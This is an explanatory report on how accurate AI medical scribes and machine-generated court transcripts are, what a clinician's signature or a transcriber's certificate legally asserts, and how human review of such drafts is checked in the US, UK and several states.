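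The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases and on all ten measures. The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain. The Hospitalist reports average scores for that case of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the software. The study has no error rate because it measured the raters' opinions of each note, and a note can lose points for poor organization and still be true. Raters may also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency notes on a version of the same scale, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated.

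The clinicians in the Annals study also had better conditions than most doctors. They wrote from a recording, whereas a doctor in a clinic may write up a visit hours later, after seeing several other patients. Comparisons from ordinary practice are more favorable to the software. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments, and the AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' own. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized, but the clinicians' were slightly more accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes made with Abridge were about as good as human scribes' notes for adult patients, but worse for children.

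Human notes also contain material with no basis in the conversation. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's evaluation of its own product, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The vendor has an interest in making that gap look small. Even so, it is unclear whether a typical AI draft is worse than the note a busy doctor would otherwise have written.

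| Study | Material | What it used as truth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes on two simulated visits from each of 20 vendors | Clinicians' judgment of each note against the recordings | Errors from all 20 vendors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five products | Experts' list of key details | 26.3% of details wrong or missing |
| Draper and colleagues | Eight acted consultations, seven products | Transcript that a person had checked | No product free of errors |
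| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, one product | The physician's memory | Serious error in 5.3% of drafts |
| *Annals* comparison | Five simulated visits, 11 products, 18 clinicians | Blinded raters' scores | Clinicians ahead on all ten measures |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, three products | Transcript, checked by AI models | Error in 31.3% of notes |

### Noise, accents and extra speakers

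Most of these recordings had clear sound and two speakers. In the Annals study, according to The Hospitalist, the gap between clinicians and software was wider with background noise or when people spoke through masks. Two of the five cases included accented speech, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of an accent from the difficulty of the visit.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to recordings of 272 simulated visits to isolate its effect. They connected a speech-recognition program to a language model themselves, so the rates do not describe any commercial scribe. Mild, steady background noise raised the share of wrong words by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of notes that an AI judge rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. When the researchers added other people's speech, the unsafe share reached 66.9% even at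 the lowest volume they tried.

Errors in a few small words caused much of the damage. In the noisy transcript, a patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before becoming breathless could manage only three or four steps. Another patient's two hours of pain became two days. In a third case the software dropped "don't", so the patient appeared to have a rash that they had denied. Vendors often advertise speech recognition by its word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, which counts a missing "don't" the same as a missing "um".

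Ontario's procurement could not show whether accents made the errors worse. Supply Ontario required vendors to describe how they controlled for bias, but it did not ask for test results or run its own bias tests. It has agreed to require results in future.

AI scribes can also copy interpreters' errors into medical notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors, and two scribes included 11 and 12 of them in their notes. The scribes most often repeated mistakes in translating the patient's words, with one scribe including eight of ten and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have trouble catching these mistakes, because the note matches what the doctor heard.

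Errors also seem to be more common when more people are in the room. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of British general practitioners in which 38% of current users said they saw more errors when several patients or carers were present. Boards and courts may have the same problem, since many people speak there and sometimes interrupt each other. The clinical error rates do not apply to minutes or transcripts, because what counts as an omission differs across these records. A wrong-speaker error that hardly matters in a clinical note could attribute one witness's testimony to another in a transcript.

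### How many errors remain after review

A hospital needs to know how many errors are left once doctors have reviewed the drafts. A simple formula gives an estimate:

errors left = notes × error rate × (1 − share caught in review)

The first two numbers come from the Davis pilot. If 5.3% of its 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, as in the sample, there were about 400 such drafts. Nobody has measured the third number well. *From authoring to editing* notes that published studies of AI scribes do not test whether clinicians catch the errors. According to The Hospitalist, Taylor Anderson, who led the five-product study, says no current research examines the edited note that enters the chart. The shares in this table are therefore assumptions.

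| Assumed share caught in review | Notes left with a serious error |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 200 |
| 75% | About 100 |
| 90% | About 40 |
| 95% | About 20 |

In the pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with detailed editing data completely unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the others, about 60 notes with serious errors would have entered the record uncorrected, even if physicians had fixed every error in the drafts they edited. The true number could be lower, because physicians have no reason to change a correct draft, or higher, because a physician who edits a draft may fix a typing mistake but miss a wrong dose.

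The error rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 drafts. Chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 3.4% and 8.2%. If 75% of the errors were caught, between 65 and 155 notes would still have a serious error. The estimate depends even more on what counts as an error. The physicians had some concern about 32% of the drafts they assessed. At that rate, with 75% still caught, about 600 notes would have an error of some kind.

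A single figure for the share caught also leaves out differences between types of error. The 19 drafts contained 23 serious errors, since some had more than one, and seven of the 23 were omissions. At that rate, the whole pilot would have produced about 490 serious errors, including 150 omissions. Suppose doctors caught 90% of the other errors but only half of the omissions, which are harder to notice. About 110 serious errors would remain, and roughly two-thirds of them would be omissions, compared with less than a third before review.

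## Reviewing and signing a medical note

Errors in a draft reach the chart unless the clinician who reviews it corrects them. A signature is often the only evidence of that review. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has detailed rules on what a signature means and who must sign.

### What the signature asserts

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tells its contractors how to check the records behind a claim. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), in effect since June 10, 2024, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". These meanings differ, since a doctor can accept responsibility for a note without knowing everything in it. When a scribe has written the note, the treating clinician's signature affirms that it "adequately documents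 the care provided", and the scribe does not have to sign.

A doctor whose signature is missing from a note can often file a separate attestation. CMS offers optional wording in which the doctor declares the entry "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts that falsifying or omitting a material fact may lead to criminal or civil liability. The words "to the best of my knowledge" leave room for an honest mistake, but they would be less help to a doctor who signed an AI draft without opening it.

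Hospitals must also follow 42 CFR 482.24, which requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) tells inspectors to look for a method that makes each author take "a specific action" to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. A doctor may not authenticate text they cannot yet see, such as dictation that nobody has transcribed, and the hospital may not treat silence as approval once a deadline has passed. CMS wrote this with dictation in mind, but a hospital whose AI scribe automatically filed unreviewed drafts after three days would break the same rule. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list this passage among its changes, though CMS may have revised it between 2009 and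 2026.

Medicare treats the signer of a note as its author, no matter who wrote it. The hospital rule requires the person responsible for the care to sign, and a scribe provides no care. If an entry is unsigned, only its author can attest to it, not a partner in the same practice. Software cannot take responsibility for a patient or sign an attestation, so Medicare can hold only the signer responsible for the text.

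According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, CMS updated its fact sheet in July 2025 to state explicitly that a physician or other practitioner must sign records transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software. The previous version, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), mentioned only human scribes. It required a doctor who relied on a medical student's note to "review and verify" it, but required only a signature on a scribe's note.

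ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* argues that Medicare's manuals are not binding, so a contractor needs some other authority to reject a late signature. CMS notes that the hospital rules are conditions for taking part in Medicare, not conditions of payment, and a breach of 482.24 does not by itself make a claim unpayable. Contractors check signatures mainly to establish who was responsible for the care and whether the document is genuine, and they do not compare the note with what the patient said.

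### Going through the draft

Clinicians should review the draft soon after the visit, while they still remember what happened. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check every draft before it enters the record, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but does not specify a number of hours. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reported the guidance on April 2, 2026, and noted that Britain's data protection regulator had contributed to it.

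In the United States, CMS expects clinicians to document a service when they provide it. In a 2024 fact sheet, it ruled out late signatures beyond the short delay that transcription causes. CGS Administrators (2025), a company that processes Medicare claims, reported in December that its reviewers were seeing more late signatures and improper amendments, but did not give a cause.

A reviewer with little time should start where errors are both common and dangerous. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, errors clustered in allergies, medications, patient identity and examination findings. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and found 1,804 changes, about nine per note. Orders for tests and procedures came up in 40% of the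 edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. The study sampled only edited notes, so it does not show how often clinicians leave a draft unchanged.

**Drugs, doses and allergies.** One draft in the Irvine study listed a patient as taking "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, and the clinician corrected the dose to 500 mg. Any doctor would notice that mistake but could miss a wrong dose that looked plausible. Comparing each drug and dose with the prescription, and each allergy with the existing list, is safer than judging whether the sentence sounds right.

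For every negative finding in the draft, such as "no chest pain" or "abdomen soft", the clinician has to recall asking the question or doing the examination. If neither happened, the clinician should delete the finding, even if it is probably true, because a later doctor may rule out a diagnosis based on it.

A draft can misstate the plan by turning a patient's history into the doctor's advice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a note in which the software wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient had talked about cancer treatment. Drafts may also state a diagnosis with too much certainty. In the Irvine study, one clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to", which keeps the next reader from treating a suspected cause as settled.

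The clinician has to add what the microphone could not pick up, such as the body language and visible distress that *Beyond human ears* mentions. Sometimes the draft includes such an observation anyway. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a draft described a patient's outward mood as "euphoric" when it was not. A psychiatrist could easily miss this error because they expect to find a description of mood in that part of the note.

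NHS England adds two checks. If the software translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation. The clinician should also remove details about other people, such as a relative's illness, if the patient's record does not need them.

The clinician should sign only after that. Under the 2009 hospital guidelines, the signature needs its own date and time because the date on the document may be the date of the visit. Once the entry is signed, the hospital must be able to show how its system prevents anyone from altering it.

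### Correcting a signed note

A clinician who finds a mistake after signing should add a correction and leave the original visible. If the note gave a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, another doctor may already have acted on it, and anyone investigating later will need to see what that doctor read. The CMS manual states that the date and author of a correction should be identifiable and the change "clearly and permanently denoted". The 2024 revision describes this as a best practice and instructs contractors not to deny a claim merely because a correction does not follow it.

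CGS Administrators is stricter, saying that amendments should be occasional and that clinicians should make none after a contractor has asked for the records. The manual's section on amendments has no such cutoff. Still, a correction that appears only after an auditor's letter invites suspicion, even if it is true. A doctor who discovers at that stage that a required signature is missing should file an attestation and leave the record unchanged.

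Patients can ask for corrections too. HIPAA's privacy rule, which most American providers have had to follow since 2003, gives a provider 60 days to act on a request, with one possible extension of 30 days. The provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach or link to the disputed entry. The rule does not let the patient delete the note. Disputing an AI draft may also be hard, since the patient will often be relying on memory to challenge a signed document.

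British patients have a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and NHS England's guidance explains how that right applies to each version. If a recording accurately captures a doctor naming the wrong diagnosis, the organization would leave the recording unchanged and mark the statement as wrong so that nobody relies on it. A patient who disputes a note can also ask the organization to restrict the data, which means it must not delete them while it considers the complaint. If the audio still exists, that request could preserve the best evidence of who is right.

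### Proof that somebody read it

OntarioMD had told doctors to review AI drafts, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario therefore recommended making confirmation mandatory. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on "the feasibility of including mandatory confirmation" in future purchases. That promise does not cover the 20 systems it has already approved. A new requirement would not reach every doctor either, because Ontario's health-care providers can buy scribes that are not on the approved list.

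A compulsory confirmation is one of four kinds of evidence that a hospital could rely on.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | Who takes responsibility for the note | Whether that person read it |
| Compulsory confirmation for each note | That the signer stated they had reviewed this draft | Whether the statement is true |
| Statement in the note that AI helped write it | That later readers should allow for AI errors | Whether anyone checked, if the software adds the line itself |
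| Audit log of edits and time | When the signer opened the draft and what they changed | Whether they were paying attention, and whether an unedited draft was correct |

Asking doctors to confirm that they have read the draft makes it harder for them to say later that they did not know they were supposed to. But the confirmation still relies on the doctor's word, like the vendors' signed statements in Ontario's test. A doctor who finishes 25 notes a day may click the box as automatically as people accept a website's terms. Asking doctors to confirm each new drug and dose separately might work better, but it would use up some of the time the software saves.

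NHS England considers it good practice to state in a letter or summary that an ambient scribe helped produce it, and suggests a closing line that also says a professional has reviewed the text. Disclosing the scribe is useful to the next reader, but software can add the claim of review to a letter that nobody has read. The consent entry in Jose Saucedo's chart has the same weakness. For scribes that are not connected to the record system, NHS England suggests the label "Audio Dictation", but a reader could not tell from this label whether AI had summarized the visit or a doctor had dictated every word.

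In the United States, a medical note may carry no label saying how it was drafted. CMS's 2024 fact sheet told doctors they did not need to document who transcribed an entry. Medicare's contractors have not always given the same guidance. CGS Administrators (2012), in a notice it updated in 2017, warned that doctors still had to note that they had used a scribe, even though the scribe no longer had to sign.

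An audit log is the only one of the four that does not depend on what the signer says. If a doctor signs a 600-word note five seconds after opening it, the doctor has not read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, since a draft may stay open for ten minutes while the doctor takes a phone call. A hospital could use the log to find signers whose times are implausible, then compare a sample of their notes with the audio before the vendor deletes it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for ongoing audits of notes and for hospitals to collect and analyze monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also warns that inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, may check whether staff are trained and can report incidents.

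Professional regulators place the duty to keep accurate records on the individual practitioner. The 2024 edition of the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors in the United Kingdom to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records, and makes no exception for text drafted by software. Guidance from Ahpra, the Australian regulator, makes practitioners responsible for checking the accuracy of records that an AI scribe creates. Neither document prescribes how practitioners should prove they checked a record. CMS encourages American physicians to consult their lawyers and malpractice insurers about electronic signatures.

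### Whether a human reviewer is enough

All these rules assume that a clinician who reads the draft will find what is wrong with it. According to *From authoring to editing*, this requires that the reviewer is good at reviewing and that the review actually takes place. The paper notes a lack of evidence on both conditions. It also cites an argument by Ohde and colleagues that hospitals have underestimated how demanding review is, because people tend to choose the easiest option and rely too much on automated help. NHS England lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the risks of AI scribes, but its main safeguard is still the user's review.

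Researchers have measured time more often than accuracy. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 332 physicians using Abridge, in which the average time spent in notes fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note, a saving of 57 seconds. Most of these doctors were therefore probably doing more than clicking "sign", but the figure combines reading with typing and editing, and the average may include a minority who hardly look. The saving is also small compared with the time a thorough check would take. Playing back one minute of audio per visit would use it up, so doctors will probably check from memory.

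Another study cited there, of 99 clinicians using a scribe called DAX, found a similar saving of about 46 seconds per patient, but the clinicians spent more time in the record system after hours. If some of that time went on reviewing drafts, they were checking them in the evening, when they remembered less of the conversation. In a third study, 86.5% of 252 physicians believed that their documentation time had fallen, but that belief had no overall link to the measured change. Doctors who misjudge how long they spend on notes may also misjudge how carefully they read them, so a survey in which they say they always check their notes would be weak evidence that they do.

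The amount of editing shows that many clinicians engage with the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) counted the everyday and clinical terms that 207 clinicians added or removed. It classed 84.5% as moderate editors, who left only 5.5% of sections unchanged. Another 13.5% were heavy editors, who removed seven or eight times as many terms, probably because they restructured whole drafts. The Davis pilot found a higher unchanged share, but it counted whole drafts rather than sections.

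A heavily edited note can still contain a serious error, and some edits only change the style. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), which studied a scribe at the telehealth company Included Health, concluded that clinicians mainly shortened the drafts and kept the meaning. The study treated the clinicians' final notes as correct because the company required a thorough review. This makes it circular as evidence about safety. If a doctor overlooked a wrong dose, the draft and the final note would match, and the study would count the error as a success.

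A better test is to have someone else check the same notes. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. If everything the software flagged was a real error, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the affected notes. The true share is probably lower, because the vendor deliberately chose two methods of different sensitivity and some of the flagged items may have been trivial. On the other hand, clinicians who know they are in a study may read more carefully than a doctor at the end of a shift.

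The most direct test would be to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the signer removes. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested AI reviewers in a similar way, using notes from which they had removed one fact known to be important. The study's title reports "omission blindness". Automated checks seem better at judging what a note contains. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. Such a checker could catch a wrong drug that a tired doctor misses, but the doctor would still have to notice most omissions.

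Supervisors who sign a note for a colleague or trainee often took no part in the conversation it records, unlike a doctor reviewing a draft from their own visit. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared notes and patient messages from g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients, with those written by clinicians. The reviewing physicians saw no clinically significant reason to edit the AI's message in 55% of scenarios, compared with 58.3% for messages by primary-care physicians and 45% for those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. By this measure, the AI's messages needed correction about as often as the human ones. But its notes were much longer and took more time to read and edit, which matters if a supervisor has only a minute for each.

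### The comparison with ordinary notes

Defenders of AI scribes reply that doctors have always signed flawed notes. Doctors rely on memory and templates, and they copy text forward from the last visit, sometimes including a problem the patient no longer has. Nobody demands a compulsory confirmation or a time log for those notes. If an AI draft with a hurried review is still more accurate than what the doctor would have written, insisting on perfect review could leave patients with worse records.

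This is a good argument against banning the software, and it gets some support from the mixed results of studies comparing AI notes with human ones. It is a weaker argument for trusting the doctor's review. A doctor who writes a note has to recall the visit to write each sentence, and will usually leave out a question they don't remember asking. When reviewing a draft, the doctor starts from a finished account, and the psychiatric study reports clinicians' concern that such summaries could influence their reasoning. The closest precedent is copied text, which doctors also sign even though nobody wrote it for that visit. But a copied error was already in the chart, where an earlier reader could have noticed it, while an AI scribe can introduce a new one at every visit.

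## Certifying a court transcript

Many courts let someone type a transcript from a recording, so the person who certifies it may never have been in the courtroom, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note was usually present for the visit. Speech recognition could now do most of that typing, and courts and court reporters disagree about how much a person must still do before certifying the result.

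### Why an appeal needs the exact words

An appeal court does not hear the witnesses again. It presumes the trial court was right, and the losing side has to show a mistake from the record. *Electronic court reporting* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes an earlier case: "if it is not in the record, it did not happen." California's Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero explained in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (2026) that a missing record counts against the person appealing, and that appeal courts have often refused to consider a claim because nobody could produce a transcript.

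A summary would not be enough, since many errors at trial are in the wording. Suppose a judge wrongly tells the jury that it can consider an old conviction. A summary stating that the judge "instructed the jury on the prior conviction" would hide the mistake.

The committee's analysis describes the case of Jameson, a California prisoner who sued his prison doctor, alleging permanent damage to his eyesight. Jameson could not afford a court reporter, the San Diego court did not supply them for civil trials, and the doctor did not hire one either. Jameson lost, and the Court of Appeal rejected his appeal because there was no transcript. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held in *Jameson v. Desta* that trial courts must provide a reporter to litigants who cannot afford one.

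### What the certificate asserts

The federal court-reporter statute, 28 U.S.C. § 753, calls for one certificate on the original notes or recording and another on any transcript made from them. The reporter or other designated individual attaches the second certificate, which makes the transcript prima facie evidence (FindLaw, 2024). CustomsMobile, which also publishes the code, had the same wording on the transcript's legal effect in November 2026.

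Sound recording in federal courts dates from 1965, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, and is now an alternative to a reporter. Since 1965, a certified recording of a guilty plea or a sentencing has not needed a transcript. The sample oath in U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022) has reporters swear to "faithfully, impartially, and truly report all court proceedings".

In California, what a certificate means depends on who signs it. As of June 2026, an official reporter there had to certify that the proceedings were correctly reported and correctly transcribed. Someone who transcribes a recording must instead declare under penalty of perjury that the transcript is full, true and correct, according to *Assembly Bill 882 (Papan), as amended on July 17, 2025* (2026), a letter from the Judicial Council of California, the state courts' policy-making body. A transcriber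 who was not at the hearing can know only that the text matches the recording, and cannot recover a witness's answer that the microphone missed.

| Arrangement | What the certifier can vouch for | What happens to an unclear word |
|---|---|---|
| Stenographer in the courtroom | What people said, from hearing it | The reporter can ask the speaker to repeat it |
| Recording that a person transcribes | That the text matches the recording | The transcriber replays it and, if that fails, marks it inaudible |
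| Machine text with little or no human review | Very little, or nothing if nobody certifies it | The software may drop it or guess |

Under § 753, machine text that nobody certifies is not an official transcript. The statute requires an "individual" to sign, so software cannot certify its own work, but it does not specify how closely that individual must check the text. One transcriber could correct a machine draft while listening to the whole recording, while another could skim the same draft without playing any audio. Both could attach the same certificate, and a judge could not tell from the transcripts which one had been checked against the recording.

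### The reporters' case

The board of the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), which represents American stenographers, adopted a new statement on AI on February 24, 2026, according to The JCR's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026). In the statement, which appears in its *Policies and Procedures Manual*, NCRA accepts AI as a "supplemental tool" but holds that it cannot replace a "trained, certified, impartial human court reporter" in creating, preserving or certifying the official record. NCRA also commits to a record "created directly from the court reporter's and/or captioner's own work product".

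That last phrase requires more than human review. A reporter who uses software to clean up her own shorthand would satisfy it, but a transcriber who corrects a machine draft of a recording probably would not, even if the result were perfect.

KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) points out that court reporters are trained to interrupt when they cannot hear a speaker and can be held legally accountable for problems with a transcript. NCRA's white paper *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that a reporter certifies what she witnessed and can account for the record from the hearing to the finished transcript. An American subpoena may not reach a transcriber abroad. The paper also cites a family lawyer who blamed the loss of a domestic violence case on 55 pages of testimony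 missing from a digitally recorded deposition.

A court reporter's ability to interrupt a witness who mumbles is hard to replace. After the witness leaves the stand, better software cannot recover a word that the microphone did not pick up. A court employee monitoring the equipment could also interrupt, but court reporters told the California Supreme Court that these employees have other duties and do not concentrate on the recording.

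Some of the white paper's other arguments are weaker. It says that a transcript by anyone other than the person who made the recording does not comply with Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. But the rule it quotes concerns testimony that a stenographer took down, and provides only that a transcript certified by that stenographer "may" prove the testimony. Section 753 expressly allows another designated individual to certify. The missing 55 pages are evidence against bad recording, whether a person or a machine does the transcribing.

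The paper's figures on speech recognition are also unreliable. It reports that a Stanford study found error rates of 35% for white women and 19% for Black women, yet quotes the researchers as saying that the tools misunderstood Black speakers twice as often as white ones. The association seems to have mixed up the groups. The study also dates from 2020, so it doesn't measure the error rate of a system that a court would buy now. The concern about unequal errors is still reasonable, and a court could test for them before buying.

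Reporters also have money at stake. In California they earn transcript fees on top of their salaries. In the federal courts, if a switch to sound recording reduces the need for reporters, funding for the surplus position normally ends after 90 days. The JCR's *U.S. Rep. Hageman and U.S. Sens. Wicker and Welch introduce legislation* (2026) reports that the association supports a federal bill introduced in 2026. According to Rep. Hageman's office, the bill would set up a 15-member task force to study the costs of speech recognition in federal courts and its effects on accuracy, privacy and litigants' rights. It would not ban the software.

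### Courts without reporters

California has the most detailed figures on how a shortage of court reporters affects the record. California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* covers family, probate and larger civil cases, in which state law generally prohibited electronic recording. Courts held 4,214,365 hearings in these cases between April 2023 and March 2026, and about 3,007,651 of them (71.3%) had no verbatim record.

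Hiring has barely helped, because the courts hired the equivalent of 381.8 full-time reporters between January 2023 and March 2026 but lost 366.3. They employed 1,101 in 2026 and estimated that they needed another 458. A litigant who hires a reporter privately pays about $3,300 a day for a trial, according to a survey of 49 lawyers.

Most of the three million hearings would never lead to an appeal. Local counts may also include some hearings that did have a record. Santa Clara County's figure of more than 56,000 hearings in 2023, for instance, came with an exception for cases in which a party had paid for a private reporter, but the county did not say how many there were. Even so, some people clearly lost the chance to appeal. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a nonprofit that helps with appeals, told the court that it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because their hearings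 had no verbatim record.

On August 10, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in that group's case. Trial courts must provide a verbatim record when a litigant who cannot afford a private reporter asks for one, and must record the hearing electronically if no reporter is available. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording of court* (2026) notes that the justices relied on the common law rather than the constitution. Four days later, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order Rescinding the General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment* (2026) withdrew the court's narrower recording policy and adopted the ruling.

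Reporters' organizations had argued that courts caused much of the shortage through poor management, and that recordings are less accurate. The justices declined to decide either point. Guerrero wrote that an electronic record "is better than no record at all". That is hard to dispute when a hearing would otherwise have no record, but it does not justify replacing an available reporter, which the ruling does not allow.

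The ruling also does not require AI. Judicial Council staff had made the same distinction, describing digital recording as "not a function of AI" in comments attached to the Judicial Council of California's *Assembly Bill 882 (Papan), as amended on June 23, 2025* (2025). A court can record every hearing and pay people to transcribe only those that someone requests.

Transcribing the recordings by hand might not take many people. About a million hearings a year have lacked a record. If litigants asked for transcripts of one in fifty, and each hearing lasted half an hour, there would be 10,000 hours of audio to transcribe each year. NCRA's white paper estimates that an average person needs four hours to transcribe one hour, so the work would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 22 full-time transcribers. If litigants asked for one in ten, it would take about 110. Both numbers are well below the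 458 missing reporters, because a reporter has to sit through every hearing, while a transcriber works only on those for which someone requests a transcript. The shortage is therefore a good argument for recording hearings, but a much weaker one for using machine transcripts that nobody checks.

### North Dakota's two transcripts of one hearing

In November 2024, North Dakota State Court Administrator Sally Holewa proposed recording audio of every proceeding from January 1, 2026, and ending the per-page fees that state-paid reporters earned for transcripts. Government Technology's *N.D. State Committee Sets Stage for AI Court Transcriptions* (2025) reports that speech recognition could then generate the transcripts. Holewa argued that a commercial vendor would be simpler and faster, and cited five states, including Alaska and Utah, that had used vendors for years.

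The state's court reporters, a Fargo law firm and every judge in three judicial districts objected. The judges worried about inaccuracy and about confidential details that reporters normally remove. They could also point to November 27, 2024, when the recording system in Bismarck and Mandan failed for hours and hearings continued only because reporters were there to take down what was said.

Opponents attached two transcripts of a November 14, 2024, hearing in Bismarck, one by a certified reporter and one by an outside vendor's speech recognition software. Kayla Richards, president of the state reporters' association, called machine transcripts "not even close to being accurate" and said the software did not identify speakers and handled strong accents poorly. Government Technology gives no error count for either version.

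Comparing two transcripts of the same hearing is a sensible way to compare methods, but one hearing chosen by one side proves little. Someone would also need to check both transcripts against the audio. If the reporter's transcript is assumed to be correct, every difference counts as a software error, even where the reporter made the mistake.

Richards also mentioned an earlier state pilot that aimed for 93% accuracy. Even that target was low for a verbatim record. At 150 words a minute, an hour of testimony has 9,000 words, so 93% accuracy would leave 630 of them wrong.

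The rulemaking committee of the state's Supreme Court voted unanimously in early 2025 to adopt the changes. People were to keep preparing the transcripts for the time being, and Holewa said the courts were following the progress of machine transcription. No current employee was to lose a job or take a pay cut.

### Rules and bills

Few of the rules mention AI. Most specify who may make or certify a transcript and leave the choice of software to that person.

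| Rule or bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.535 | Makes the written transcript the official record and requires approved reporters or transcriptionists | In force, as amended January 1, 2026 |
| Arizona code § 7-206 | Sets standards for certified reporters and their transcripts | In force, as amended July 1, 2026 |
| Minnesota draft bill | Would allow AI if a qualified reporter checks and certifies the result | Draft, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027 |
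| California AB 1189 | Would have let certified transcriptionists certify transcripts of recordings | Failed February 2, 2026 |
| California AB 882 | Would allow recording in more civil cases until 2028, with conditions on hiring reporters | Senate hearing cancelled June 30, 2026 |

Florida's *Rule 2.535. Court Reporting* (2026) allows a chief judge to have proceedings recorded and transcribed later. The transcriptionist must meet the court's standards for training and certification and acts as an officer of the court. The rule does not prohibit the transcriptionist from starting with a machine draft. In death penalty trials, however, it prohibits digital reporting and calls for a reporter who can produce text in real time, if one is available.

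The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-206* (2026) replaces grand jurors' names with numbers in transcripts, corrects a citation and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. None of these changes concerns AI.

Minnesota's draft is the only one of the five that sets rules for AI directly. The Minnesota Legislature's *A bill for an act relating to official court reporters* would prohibit using AI output as the sole basis for an official record. A qualified court reporter would have to monitor the software live or review its output afterwards, then certify that the record is accurate and name the tool. The court would keep a record of who did the checking and how. If the machine text and the checked version differed, the checked version would prevail.

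Naming the tool and documenting the method would partly solve the problem of identical certificates, because a lawyer could find out whether anyone had listened to the audio. But the draft doesn't require anyone to listen. The draft would also have the reporter verify that the record reflects the "context, and intent" of the proceedings. That is an odd requirement for a verbatim record, since a reporter can vouch that a witness said "fine" but not that the witness meant it.

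The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1189* (2025) would have created two occupations. Certified digital reporters would have run the recording equipment and warned participants when it malfunctioned, and legal transcriptionists would have transcribed the recordings and certified the transcripts. A high-school education would have been enough to qualify as a transcriptionist, whereas shorthand reporters must pass a demanding skills test. CalMatters' *AB 1189* (2025) lists the bill as failed.

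A union that represents court reporters sponsored AB 882, and the California Court Reporters Association supported it, even though it would have expanded recording. The Judicial Council, which wants more recording, opposed the bill unless it was amended, because courts that used its new recording power would have had to offer jobs to nearly every qualified reporter who applied. The Assembly passed it in June 2025 by 62 votes to 4. The last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB882* (2025) is the cancellation of a Senate hearing at the author's request. Six weeks after that cancellation, the Supreme Court required much of the recording that the bill would have allowed.

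The legislature did pass a smaller measure, AB 2783, which became law on September 18, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2783* (2026). It lets applicants use a national certification for part of the licensing exam and extends trials of remote reporting, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Court reporting* (2026). Both changes aim to increase the supply of human reporters.

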